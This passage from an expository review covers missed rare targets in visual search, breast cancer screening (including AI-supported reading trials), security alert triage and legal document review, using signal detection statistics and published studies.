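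Covering the searched areas hurt students' performance on the Waldo pictures. They cleared the pictures after about 19 seconds instead of 30 and returned to areas much less often. Each area contained many figures, so a student could leave it without examining them all, and the veil discouraged them from going back. This can't explain why feedback didn't help with the letters, since each area held only one letter. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that such feedback assumes people miss things because they don't look at them. A veil marking an area as searched didn't help students who had looked at a T there without recognising it.

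### Matching the remedy to the miss

Reducing search errors requires getting readers to look at the places they skip. Li and colleagues did this by drawing a yellow box around every letter, T or L, on a mottled background. With the boxes, people missed fewer of the faintest Ts, but there was little difference for brighter ones. Eye tracking showed that people's fixations also fell closer to the letters. When people still missed a faint T, they had usually looked at it briefly and moved on.

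In earlier online tests, Li's group tried guiding people around the display with a dot that jumped to random places and a window that moved around the screen, but neither reduced misses. Kundel's group found in 1980 that showing readers a chest X-ray one section at a time produced more false alarms without helping them find more nodules. The yellow boxes probably worked because they pointed to objects that could be targets. In a medical image, software would first have to find those objects, and readers might pay less attention to anything it left unmarked.

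The letter experiments support a second look to reduce recognition errors, at least when the target is clearly visible. Looking twice at the displays of 18 letters would have cut misses from 41% to 20%. False alarms were rare, at under 2%, so the main drawback of checking again was the extra time. When targets are ambiguous, each extra look is also another chance to report something harmless.

Reducing decision errors requires better judgment of things the reader has already looked at. Training on cases with a known diagnosis or comparison with a patient's earlier images may help. Kundel's group also circled the places where trainee radiologists had looked for more than a second, then had them view the chest image again. Their performance improved by 16% with no increase in false alarms. A second viewing without circles did not improve performance, so the benefit of looking twice at letters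 may not extend to nodules, especially when the same reader looks again immediately.

Readers who repeatedly miss a faint target need a different view of it, such as an image with higher contrast or one from another angle. Another reader or software may help if they can detect the target more easily.

A checklist that makes radiologists consider each kind of abnormality separately may help reduce subsequent search misses. Nartker and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 by asking people to search for several targets at once, some specific (a particular hammer) and others broad (any animal). People tended to miss the broad targets. Strengthening their memory of the targets didn't help, and neither did giving them separate responses for specific and broad targets. They missed fewer broad targets only when they had to answer for every kind of target in turn, which took much longer.

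## Breast screening: laboratory findings tested in a working service

Most of the experiments on rare targets took place in laboratories, where participants know that they are being tested and that a missed target harms nobody. Researchers have looked for the same effects in breast screening professionals doing their ordinary work. Apparently healthy women come for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and a radiologist or other trained reader decides whether to call each woman back for further tests. Screening services call this "recall", a different meaning from the document reviewers' use of the word for the hit rate. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer.

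### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether rarity makes radiologists miss cancers in a real clinic. They added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to a hospital's normal workload under invented names. They spread these cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with a cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, and none of them reported recognising a case as out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing it was a study.

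| | Normal workload, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases recalled | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically reliable, but the difference in false alarms was not. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so none was impossible to see.

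The signal detection formulas give a criterion of about −0.28 in the test session and 0.16 in the clinic, the same shift towards strictness that rarity produces in baggage experiments. Discriminability is also lower in the clinic, at 1.4 instead of 1.8, but the difference could be chance because there were so few cases. The 95% interval for the clinic's miss rate alone runs from about 19% to 44%. The clinic's 30% miss rate is also not an estimate of the hospital's usual rate, because the test cases included some cancers that an earlier reader had missed.

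The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and so should have missed fewer cancers there. But a false alarm in the test session did not frighten a patient or have any other consequence, which could by itself have made the radiologists more willing to report cancer. The researchers could not remove this difference, because radiologists would notice at once if half of a clinic's patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require thousands of healthy cases. They suggest planting cases among women who have already come back for further tests, since cancer is more common in that group.

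Evans and colleagues describe laboratory work by Gur and colleagues that offers some support. Changing the prevalence did not affect how well readers told cancers from healthy cases, but a later analysis found a change in their confidence ratings that fits a shift in the criterion.

### A trial of reading order

In England, two people read each woman's mammograms. They work through batches of about 40 women, usually in the same order. If their hit rate fell during a batch, as in the vigilance decrement, both readers would be more likely to miss cancers in the women at the end. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy by having one reader start from the other end of the batch.

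Software randomly assigned each batch to the same order or opposite orders. The trial ran at 46 screening centres, in most cases for a year, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was reliable. Before the trial, records from eight centres had suggested that opposite orders would find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The trial's 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, which excludes a gain of that size. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as planned, so the trial may slightly understate any effect. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision,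 but the 16 centres that hid it had the same result.

Reversing the order did not help because there was little decline to offset. A reader's odds of finding a cancer were almost the same at the 40th woman as at the first (odds ratio 0.987, interval 0.929 to 1.048). The recall rate for a single reader fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Readers therefore became more reluctant to recall women as they went through a batch, and the women they stopped recalling were mostly healthy.

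### Two hundred mammograms without a break

A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes to read, and in laboratory tasks the vigilance decrement often takes that long to develop, so the trial's batches were too short to rule out a decline in longer sessions. But many readers went straight from one batch to the next, and Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the computer's time stamps to reconstruct these longer sessions. They counted 20 minutes without a decision as a break. They also had three years of follow-up on 1,069,566 women. Screening had found 8,761 cancers in this group, and another 2,046 were later found through symptoms.

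The hit rate did not reliably change over 200 mammograms. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. This pattern appeared whichever end of the batch readers started from, so differences between the women did not cause it. Readers recalled more women again after a break, and recalled the most at the start of a working day.

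Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves during a session, and they recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish. But when cancer is this rare, overall accuracy depends almost entirely on how often readers raise false alarms.

The evidence that the hit rate stays steady is weaker. Every five extra mammograms multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by an estimated 0.998, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 mammograms, or 40 such steps, the odds fall by an estimated 8% or so (0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92), with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

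A stricter criterion alone would produce a fall of about this size. Suppose a reader has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 4%, then becomes strict enough to cut the false alarm rate to 2.6%. If discriminability stays the same, the hit rate drops to about 74%, a relative fall of 7%. The English data are compatible with a fall of that size, but also with no fall.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which the researchers contrast with their own, found that cancers detected fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 mammograms. The English estimate for the same stretch is a fall of about 4%, so the two countries may not differ much. The Norwegian readers could also have put off difficult cases until later, which would complicate comparing early and late cases.

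Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the pattern with the two thresholds from the baggage research. As a session goes on, readers stop searching sooner and require more evidence before recalling a woman. If they start a session recalling women for very slight signs, they can become much stricter before they miss many cancers.

These findings are consistent with Mackworth's clock experiments, because the conditions were different. Mackworth's signals soon disappeared, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen, and readers set their own pace and choose their own breaks. Readers are also qualified specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year and have their results audited regularly. The trial did not vary any of these conditions, so it cannot show which of them protects readers. A small study of 22 baggage screeners, also described in the 2024 paper, found limited evidence of a decline at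 low or moderate workloads, but a decline did develop when the workload was high.

Readers can take a break when they feel tired, so the results for the 200th mammogram come only from sessions that readers chose to continue. Readers might do worse if an employer made everyone work that long.

A whole day's work may also have effects that a two-hour session doesn't. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists working shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first reports and the final ones rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. In a study of 2.9 million examinations, longer shifts and heavier workloads were also associated with more major discrepancies. Both studies were observational and covered many kinds of image, so they limit how far the breast screening result applies but don't contradict it.

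### Two readers and an arbiter

If two readers each missed 20% of cancers, and their misses were independent, 4% of cancers (0.2 × 0.2) would be missed by both. The true figure is higher because two readers tend to miss the same hard cancers.

Let m be the chance that a reader misses a particular cancer. If two equally skilled readers judge separately, then across all cancers

share missed by both = (average of m)² + variance of m

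The two shares are equal only when every cancer is equally hard. Suppose that a fifth of cancers are hard, and that each reader misses 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Each reader misses 20% of all cancers, but both readers miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 13%, of them. The repeatable misses in the letter searches are the same problem, except that there the same person looked twice.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured the gain from a second reader in 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The second readers did not know the first readers' decisions.

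| | First reader alone | Added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| Healthy women recalled | 2,312 | 530 |

The second reader increased cancer detection by 13%. About one in seven of the extra recalls revealed a cancer, compared with about one in five of the first reader's.

The share of cancers missed by both readers cannot be calculated from these figures by assuming that the readers err independently. Two equally good, independent readers would each miss about 13% of cancers and together miss less than 2%. But *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme, which found only about 70% to 72% of cancers despite double reading.

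Some of the cancers in that remaining 28% to 30% were not visible on the mammograms. In *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 1,225 women whose cancer was found at a later screening. They judged that the earlier reader had missed 22% of the cancers, that another 32% had shown only minimal signs, and that 46% had not been visible. Because the radiologists knew where each cancer had appeared, they could see faint signs more easily than the earlier readers could.

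The length of the follow-up affects the share of cancers that readers appear to catch. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first readers in the English health service flagged only 43.7% of cancers, because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. Many of those may have grown after the mammogram.

Services settle disagreements between two readers by arbitration. Of the 46 centres in the reading-order trial, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. Arbitration removes many false alarms. According to *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, first readers in England wanted to recall 3.90% of women who had attended before, and second readers 3.61%. After arbitration, the services recalled 3.01%. In the Dutch figures, by contrast, the second reader increased recalls.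 Double reading can therefore raise or lower the recall rate, depending on how a service handles disagreements.

Arbitration can also dismiss a cancer that one reader found. *Third opinion cancers* (Anandan, Walden and colleagues, 2021) identified 28 cancers in one year at Leeds that went to a third opinion after one of the first two readers missed or misinterpreted them. A count of cancers caught by arbitration leaves out any that the arbiters wrongly cleared.

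A second reader encounters cancer as rarely as the first. If this rarity makes both readers strict, they may pass over some of the same doubtful signs that a more lenient reader would report.

### Software in place of some second readings

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader. The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without the software.

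*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews these results together with the earlier analyses of detection and workload.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
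| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. The increases in cancers found and in the hit rate were both statistically reliable.

Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They matter because a programme that finds more cancers at screening might still miss dangerous ones. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would not increase the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim because the upper limit was below 1.20, but it did not establish that AI-supported reading reduced the rate, because the interval included 1.

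The higher hit rate also needs careful interpretation because the trial calculated it by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers were only 0.2 per 1,000 lower. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra finds would have raised the hit rate to 78%. The next screening round might have found some of these additional cancers anyway, and others might never have caused harm. The improvement appeared in invasive cancers and not in those still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that the extra finds were mostly harmless. None of the three analyses measured deaths or the detection of harmless cancers.

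The Swedish MASAI trial changed both the number of readers and the software support they received, so its results can't separate the two effects. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which radiologists worked alone. With software support, they found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.01, and recalls did not reliably change. The support probably accounts for part of the gain in MASAI too.

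### What sorting does to prevalence

Scores like these split a queue into groups with very different prevalences. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* gives figures for 11,998 examinations from a working screening programme.

| Risk according to the software | Examinations | Cancers found | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,917 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Intermediate | 3,730 | 32 | 0.9% |
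| High | 351 | 75 | 21% |

Prevalence in the whole queue was 0.9%. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports a similar spread in the United States, where radiologists found 0.6, 10.4 and 136 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the three groups.

A reader who knows which group an examination belongs to has good reason to use a different criterion for each. With a d′ of 2, a reader who wanted only to minimise errors would find about 9% of cancers in the mixed queue and about 64% in the high-risk group, where cancer is more common. Real readers are much more lenient because they treat a missed cancer as far worse than a false alarm, but sorting should make them even more lenient in the high-risk group. Sorting puts most of the cancers where readers expect to find them, without planting any cases in the queue.

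The low-prevalence effect should then be worst in the low-risk group. That would do little harm if the group held only one cancer in 7,917 examinations, but the table counts only detected cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, only one reader would have examined the mammograms for the other 55% of interval cancers, and a low score might also have wrongly reassured that reader.

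A service could measure that reader's hit rate by planting a few known cancers with low scores, much as Evans and colleagues planted known cancers in the ordinary workload. They proposed making such tests a routine part of quality checks.

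## Security analysts working through alerts and logs

Network monitoring software also flags suspicious items for people to review, but nearly all of them are harmless, unlike those in the high-risk group in breast screening. These reviewers work in a security operations centre (SOC), typically a team of two to ten people who monitor an organisation's computers, often around the clock.

### From log entry to closed alert

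Firewalls, servers and laptops keep logs, which are running records of events such as logins and network connections. Some detection tools check these events against rules, including signatures, which describe known attacks. Others flag whatever is unusual for a particular user or machine. A central security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the results, links related ones and presents them to an analyst as alerts.

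The analyst sees the name of the rule that set off the alert, the time, the machines involved, the number of events and whether the firewall let them through. To decide whether the alert is real, which analysts call triage, they usually also have to check the raw logs or a database of the organisation's machines. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes six cases from a European security operations centre (SOC). In one, an internal machine was probing others for openings, and 2,034 events in four hours set off 15 alerts. The database showed that the machine was the organisation's own security scanner. In another case, a single alert based on just two events was real. A computer had tried to contact a server that criminals use to control infected machines.

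Junior analysts usually assess alerts first, closing those they think are harmless and passing suspicious ones to senior colleagues. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) found that SOCs do review old alerts, but mainly to find rules that fire too often and need adjusting. Such a review might miss an intrusion if an analyst had closed the alert for it by mistake.

### The base-rate problem

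Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when intrusions are rare. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a small organisation whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records contain evidence of an intrusion.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of those 20 records and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Then

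share of alerts that are real = (20 × 0.9) ÷ (20 × 0.9 + 999,980 × 0.001) = 18 ÷ 1,018 ≈ 1.8%

A false alarm rate of 0.1% sounds close to perfect, and people who forget how rare intrusions are will expect most alerts to be real. This mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, is easier to make because security staff often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false (98% in this example) rather than the share of harmless records that the detector flags.

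Catching more intrusions barely raises the share of alerts that are real. Even a detector that flagged all 20 intrusion records would raise it only to 2%. Reducing false alarms raises it much more.

| Detector's false alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Real alerts the analyst reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% | 10.0 |
| 0.001% | 18 | 10 | 64% | 16.2 |

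The last column assumes an analyst with a d′ of 2 who tries only to minimize errors, and who therefore lowers the criterion for reporting an alert as real alerts become a larger share of the queue. The analyst could then report more intrusive records even if the detector flagged fewer of them. If a stricter detector flagged only 10 of the 20 intrusive records, along with 100 harmless ones, the same analyst would report 4.4 of the 10, compared with 2.8 when the detector flagged 18.

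Real analysts treat a missed intrusion as much worse than a wasted check, so they should report more alerts than these figures suggest. An analyst who reported 84% of real alerts, however rare they were, would do better with the original detector, finding 15 real alerts instead of 8, but would need enough time to judge all 1,018 alerts properly.

An intrusion also gives the analyst several chances to catch it, because each intrusion in the example produces nine real alerts on average. If the analyst reports 16% of real alerts and judges each independently, the chance of reporting at least one of the nine is about 78%. But alerts from the same intrusion often look alike, so an analyst who dismisses one will probably dismiss the others too.

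### What fills the queue

The largest count of real alerts here comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a nine-person security operations team protects a research network with more than 17,000 users. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts from the center's network monitoring between 2018 and 2022, with daily totals of 24,000 to 134,000. At five minutes each, even 24,000 alerts would take 2,000 hours to check, while nine people working eight hours each have a combined 72 hours a day. The team therefore depends on automation, and since 2020 a router has handled some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the address that caused them.

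Only about 0.01% of the alerts were connected to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, which correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a rule that detects outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly keep because older programs need them. Another rule looked for the database command "drop table" and fired whenever a furniture seller sold a drop-leaf table.

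The distinction between false positives and benign triggers may explain why two interview studies differ. The earlier one, by Kokulu and colleagues, found that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a serious problem. Many of the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed complained about false positives, but also said that the tools were often applying their rules correctly. Staff who don't count benign triggers as false positives will report fewer false positives, even though each benign trigger still takes time to check.

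The 0.01% figure refers to alerts, and a single attack can trigger many of them. In November 2021 an attacker got into one of the centre's servers through a badly configured database and used the server to attack other machines. Yang and colleagues linked about 1,100 alerts to this attack, 1,069 of them from attempts to log in elsewhere. The SOC had many chances to notice the attack, but most came after the attacker had got in.

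Four of the 11 successful attacks known from those years caused no network alert, so analysts could not have detected them by reading the alerts more carefully. Other tools or people could still notice them, and the count of 11 excludes any attack that nobody discovered.

The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so other organisations may see a different mix of alerts. In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, one analyst reported finding one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 in 200. The 99% false-positive figure in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement.

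### How analysts cope

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven security operations centers (SOCs). Twelve of the survey respondents agreed that most detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and 11 said they sometimes relied on experience and intuition instead of the alerts. Interviewees described starting with the tools they trusted and using what they knew about a network to explain odd activity. That knowledge goes out of date when colleagues don't report changes. One SOC investigated a large amount of strange traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool.

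Employers can push analysts either to dismiss real intrusions or to raise false alarms. Some SOCs judge their staff by how many alerts they close, which rewards quick dismissals. But analysts who work for outside customers told the researchers that they forwarded many doubtful alerts because they feared fines or looking incompetent. Their threshold for forwarding an alert may therefore be quite low, even though real intrusions are rare. The researchers reached most participants through senior managers. The interviews record what participants said about their work and did not measure how many intrusions they missed.

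In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues tested the decisions of 12 full-time analysts by giving each of them six cases from their own SOC. The analysts had their usual tools and half an hour to judge all six cases, two of which were real. They gave the right verdict 60 times out of 72 (83%), and they recognised a real case 19 times out of 24, a hit rate of 79%.

That hit rate comes from only two alerts, so it is weak evidence about other intrusions. A third of the cases were real, far more than in a normal queue, and the analysts knew they were taking part in a study. Both conditions probably made them more willing to report. The correct answers were also open to argument. Moosmann and colleagues counted a routine Windows connection check as a false alarm, but noted that the machine should never have made one.

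The analysts had more trouble explaining their verdicts. They correctly explained only 22 of the 60 verdicts they got right. Eleven analysts rightly dismissed an alert caused by software developers' normal traffic, but only one explained why it was harmless. Some of the others said only that it looked normal. Several analysts also complained that information was missing when it was in the logs or the database, so the difficulty was finding it in time.

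An analyst can recognise a harmless pattern without being able to describe it, and a poor written answer may only reflect the half-hour time limit. Still, an analyst who closes alerts because they look normal can easily miss an intruder whose activity also looks normal. Neither years of experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. The analysts who did best compared several log fields, checked the database and searched for related events.

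### Watching for attacks in the laboratory

Few experiments have tested whether security analysts get worse at their work during a shift. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) found only three tasks built to test this, all from research for the US Air Force.

McIntire and colleagues had 20 military and civilian network defenders complete four 40-minute watches. The defenders memorised three suspicious combinations of network address and port number and had to spot them while also watching a graph for traffic that rose above a red line. Their performance began to decline in under 20 minutes, and their blinking, pupil size and eye movements changed as it did.

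Sawyer and colleagues had participants watch a scrolling list of connections and report any new entry whose addresses and port numbers matched one already on the screen. Each group saw 8 or 16 entries a minute, and either 5% or 20% of them were signals, meaning matching entries. (The review calls this difference in frequency "signal salience", which usually means how noticeable a signal is.) The group with rare signals at the faster rate had the lowest hit rate throughout and finished at about 44%, while the other three finished near 78%. When signals were rare, hit rates also dropped sharply after about half an hour.

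The results fit the older findings on fast events and rare signals, but the review gives only hit rates, so the reason for the decline is unclear. Even the rare signals made up one event in 20, while at the supercomputing centre only about one alert in 10,000 was relevant.

Guidetti and colleagues argue that these tasks are not much like the job. Analysts work across several screens, interpret each alert in light of the others and face sudden changes in workload, whereas the experiments used one screen and a steady flow of events. By the reviewers' count, McIntire's task left out eight of the 11 core skills that the US Department of Defense requires of its analysts. Performance on a 40-minute watch is also weak evidence of performance over a working day of more than ten hours.

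An entry on a scrolling list also disappears quickly, whereas an alert normally stays in the queue until somebody closes it. The experiments therefore apply best to analysts who watch a live display. Analysts who clear a queue may sustain their performance as well as the mammogram readers did.

Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas then built a more realistic test, with three screens and tasks that require some security knowledge. In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (2023), they report that performance improved over time when they kept the task at its hardest setting, perhaps because people were still learning it. Performance declined when they made the task steadily harder, but the growing difficulty alone may explain that decline, so the test does not establish that time on watch made anyone worse.

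### What "alert fatigue" lumps together

People use "alert fatigue" for almost any failure to act on an alert in a busy SOC. The term covers at least three different problems, and each needs its own remedy.

Analysts' attention may fall as a shift goes on. A tired or distracted analyst will then miss even obvious signs of an attack, whichever tool reported them, but should do better after a break.

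An attentive analyst may also require strong evidence before calling an alert an intrusion, because real intrusions are so rare. The analyst then mainly misses intrusions with ambiguous signs, and does so throughout the shift. Breaks would not help with this, but planted alerts might, as planted weapons did in baggage searches.

Reasoned discounting applies to particular alarms. If a rule has fired 1,000 times for every real intrusion and each check takes five minutes, finding one intrusion through that rule takes about 83 hours. An analyst with a long queue may sensibly spend those hours on alerts from a better tool. The analyst could be alert and willing to report intrusions in general, yet close the alert for an obvious one because the rule that raised it has been wrong so often. The remedy is to improve or replace the rule, since telling the analyst to try harder would only take time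 from more useful checks.

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on research in power stations, mills and other industrial plants. From this he judged that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. Analysts in the SOCs described above still check queues in which far more than half the alerts are false, though nobody measured how carefully they check them.

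Intruders can exploit distrust of alarms. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during business hours, when guards are used to false alarms. Intruders today can flood a SOC with harmless alerts before the real attack. Guidetti and colleagues describe this as a way to wear down analysts' attention. A flood would also make real alerts a smaller share of the total, give analysts reason to distrust the rule that produces them, and leave less time for each check.

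A security operations centre (SOC) could plant test alerts to find out why its analysts miss attacks. The alerts would contain either obvious or faint evidence of an attack, come from both trusted and distrusted rules, and appear both early and late in the shift. If analysts missed obvious alerts from trusted rules mainly towards the end of the shift, the likely cause would be falling attention. If they missed faint alerts from every rule throughout the shift, that would suggest they had raised their criterion, meaning they needed stronger evidence before reporting an attack. If they missed obvious alerts only from distrusted rules, that would suggest they were giving those rules' alerts less weight.

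### The Capita breach

Sometimes a valid alert goes unanswered because a SOC has too few people. On 22 March 2023 an employee of Capita, a British outsourcing company, accidentally downloaded a malicious file. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, reported in *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) that a high-priority alert followed within ten minutes. Capita's systems took some automatic action, but the company took 58 hours to disconnect the infected device from the network, against a target of one hour.

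During those 58 hours the intruder exploited Capita's systems, and the attack continued after the device was isolated. The intruder copied nearly a terabyte of data on 29 and 30 March, then used ransomware and reset every user's password on 31 March, which locked staff out. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) reports that the intruder took the data of 6,656,037 people.

The regulator found that the SOC was understaffed and had fallen well short of its response targets for at least six months, so a momentary lapse by one analyst is unlikely to explain the whole delay. The finding also suggests that analysts may not reach an alert in time, a problem that none of the accounts of alert fatigue covers. Suppose one analyst can check 96 alerts in an eight-hour day and 120 arrive each day. After 30 days, 720 are waiting. If the analyst takes the oldest first, a new alert will wait more than a week,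 even if the analyst never loses concentration.

A SOC can move urgent alerts to the front of the queue, but Capita's alert was already marked as high priority. It is unclear from the regulator's summary whether anyone saw the alert early and misjudged it. The slow response was only one cause of the damage. Capita had also not properly separated its administrator accounts, which let the intruder move between systems, and it had not fixed this weakness after at least three warnings.

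Intruders stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a new detection tool caught the malicious software, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a second SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The researchers suggest that staff there may have distrusted the alarm. Target had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the software automatically. Many SOCs avoid such features because a false alarm could then interrupt the business.

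### Sending people fewer false alarms

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing detection rules, cites research suggesting that overly broad rules are a bigger concern than gaps in coverage. SOCs often respond to the unnecessary alerts from broad rules by adding software that sorts, ranks or groups alerts. This can shorten the queue, but the rules keep producing the unnecessary alerts. Narrower rules would prevent them, though analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that some rules are deliberately broad so that they catch many variants of an attack.

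Hospitals face a similar choice with bedside monitors, which sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level crosses a limit, but also when a sensor slips. Suppose the monitors on a ward sound 200 times in a shift, 10 of those alarms need a nurse, and the nurses have time to answer 50. If the nurses can't tell which alarms need them, they will reach only two or three of the 10 patients who need help. If each monitor waited a few seconds before sounding, so that brief disturbances didn't set it off, the total might fall to 50. The nurses could then answer every alarm and reach all 10 patients, though a few seconds later.

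## Lawyers searching large document collections

Lawyers in a large lawsuit may have to search millions of emails and files with no alerts to flag the important ones. In US civil cases, each side must hand over the documents the other side has a right to request, a process called discovery. Lawyers call documents that fit the request "responsive." If a party hands over too few responsive documents, the judge may tell the jury to assume that the missing ones would have hurt its case. If it hands over too many documents, it wastes money and may reveal confidential exchanges with its lawyers.

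Researchers have measured this work since the 1980s, longer than any other case of people searching text in bulk. They report both the hit rate and precision, which is the share of selected documents that are responsive.

### Documents that nobody opened

Lawyers can search by keyword and read only the results. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested this with two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. Two paralegals searched almost 40,000 documents for them. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they believed they had found over 75% of the relevant documents.

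To find out what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to hold relevant documents. The lawyers judged the samples for relevance without knowing where they came from. Across 40 requests, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, with results for single requests ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%. The true average was probably lower, because the estimate left out relevant documents in the rest of the collection.

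The lawyers missed these documents because nobody had guessed which words were in them. People who might be to blame for an accident called it a "difficulty" or an "unfortunate situation", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everybody knew why they were there. Blair and Maron found five names for one piece of equipment and stopped looking for more only because they ran out of time.

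Long queries made this worse. Suppose a query requires five terms to appear together. If the searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each term, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it, the query will find 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the relevant documents. But 79% of the documents they received were relevant, so the lawyers had no reason to suspect how many others were missing.

### Reading everything

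Reading every document avoids the need to guess search terms, but it is expensive. When the US Department of Justice examined the merger of the telephone companies Verizon and MCI, 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items. They worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months, at a cost of $13.6 million. For *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two teams of five experienced reviewers reread a random sample of 5,000 documents about two years later, without seeing the original decisions.

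| Reviews compared | Both marked responsive | Only one marked responsive | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lawyers and Team A | 238 | 1,221 | 16% |
| Original lawyers and Team B | 263 | 1,400 | 16% |
| Team A and Team B | 580 | 1,487 | 28% |

Overlap is the number of documents both teams marked, divided by the number at least one team marked. Teams A and B gave the same verdict on 70% of the documents, but most of those were documents both had dismissed. Team A marked 24% of the sample and Team B 29%. If each had marked that many at random, they would still have agreed on about 61%.

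Other reviewers disagree as much. In 2011 Barnett and Godjevac, consultants at a software company, reported on seven teams that had reviewed the same 28,000 documents. All seven teams agreed on only 43% of the documents, including the 9% of the total that every team marked responsive.

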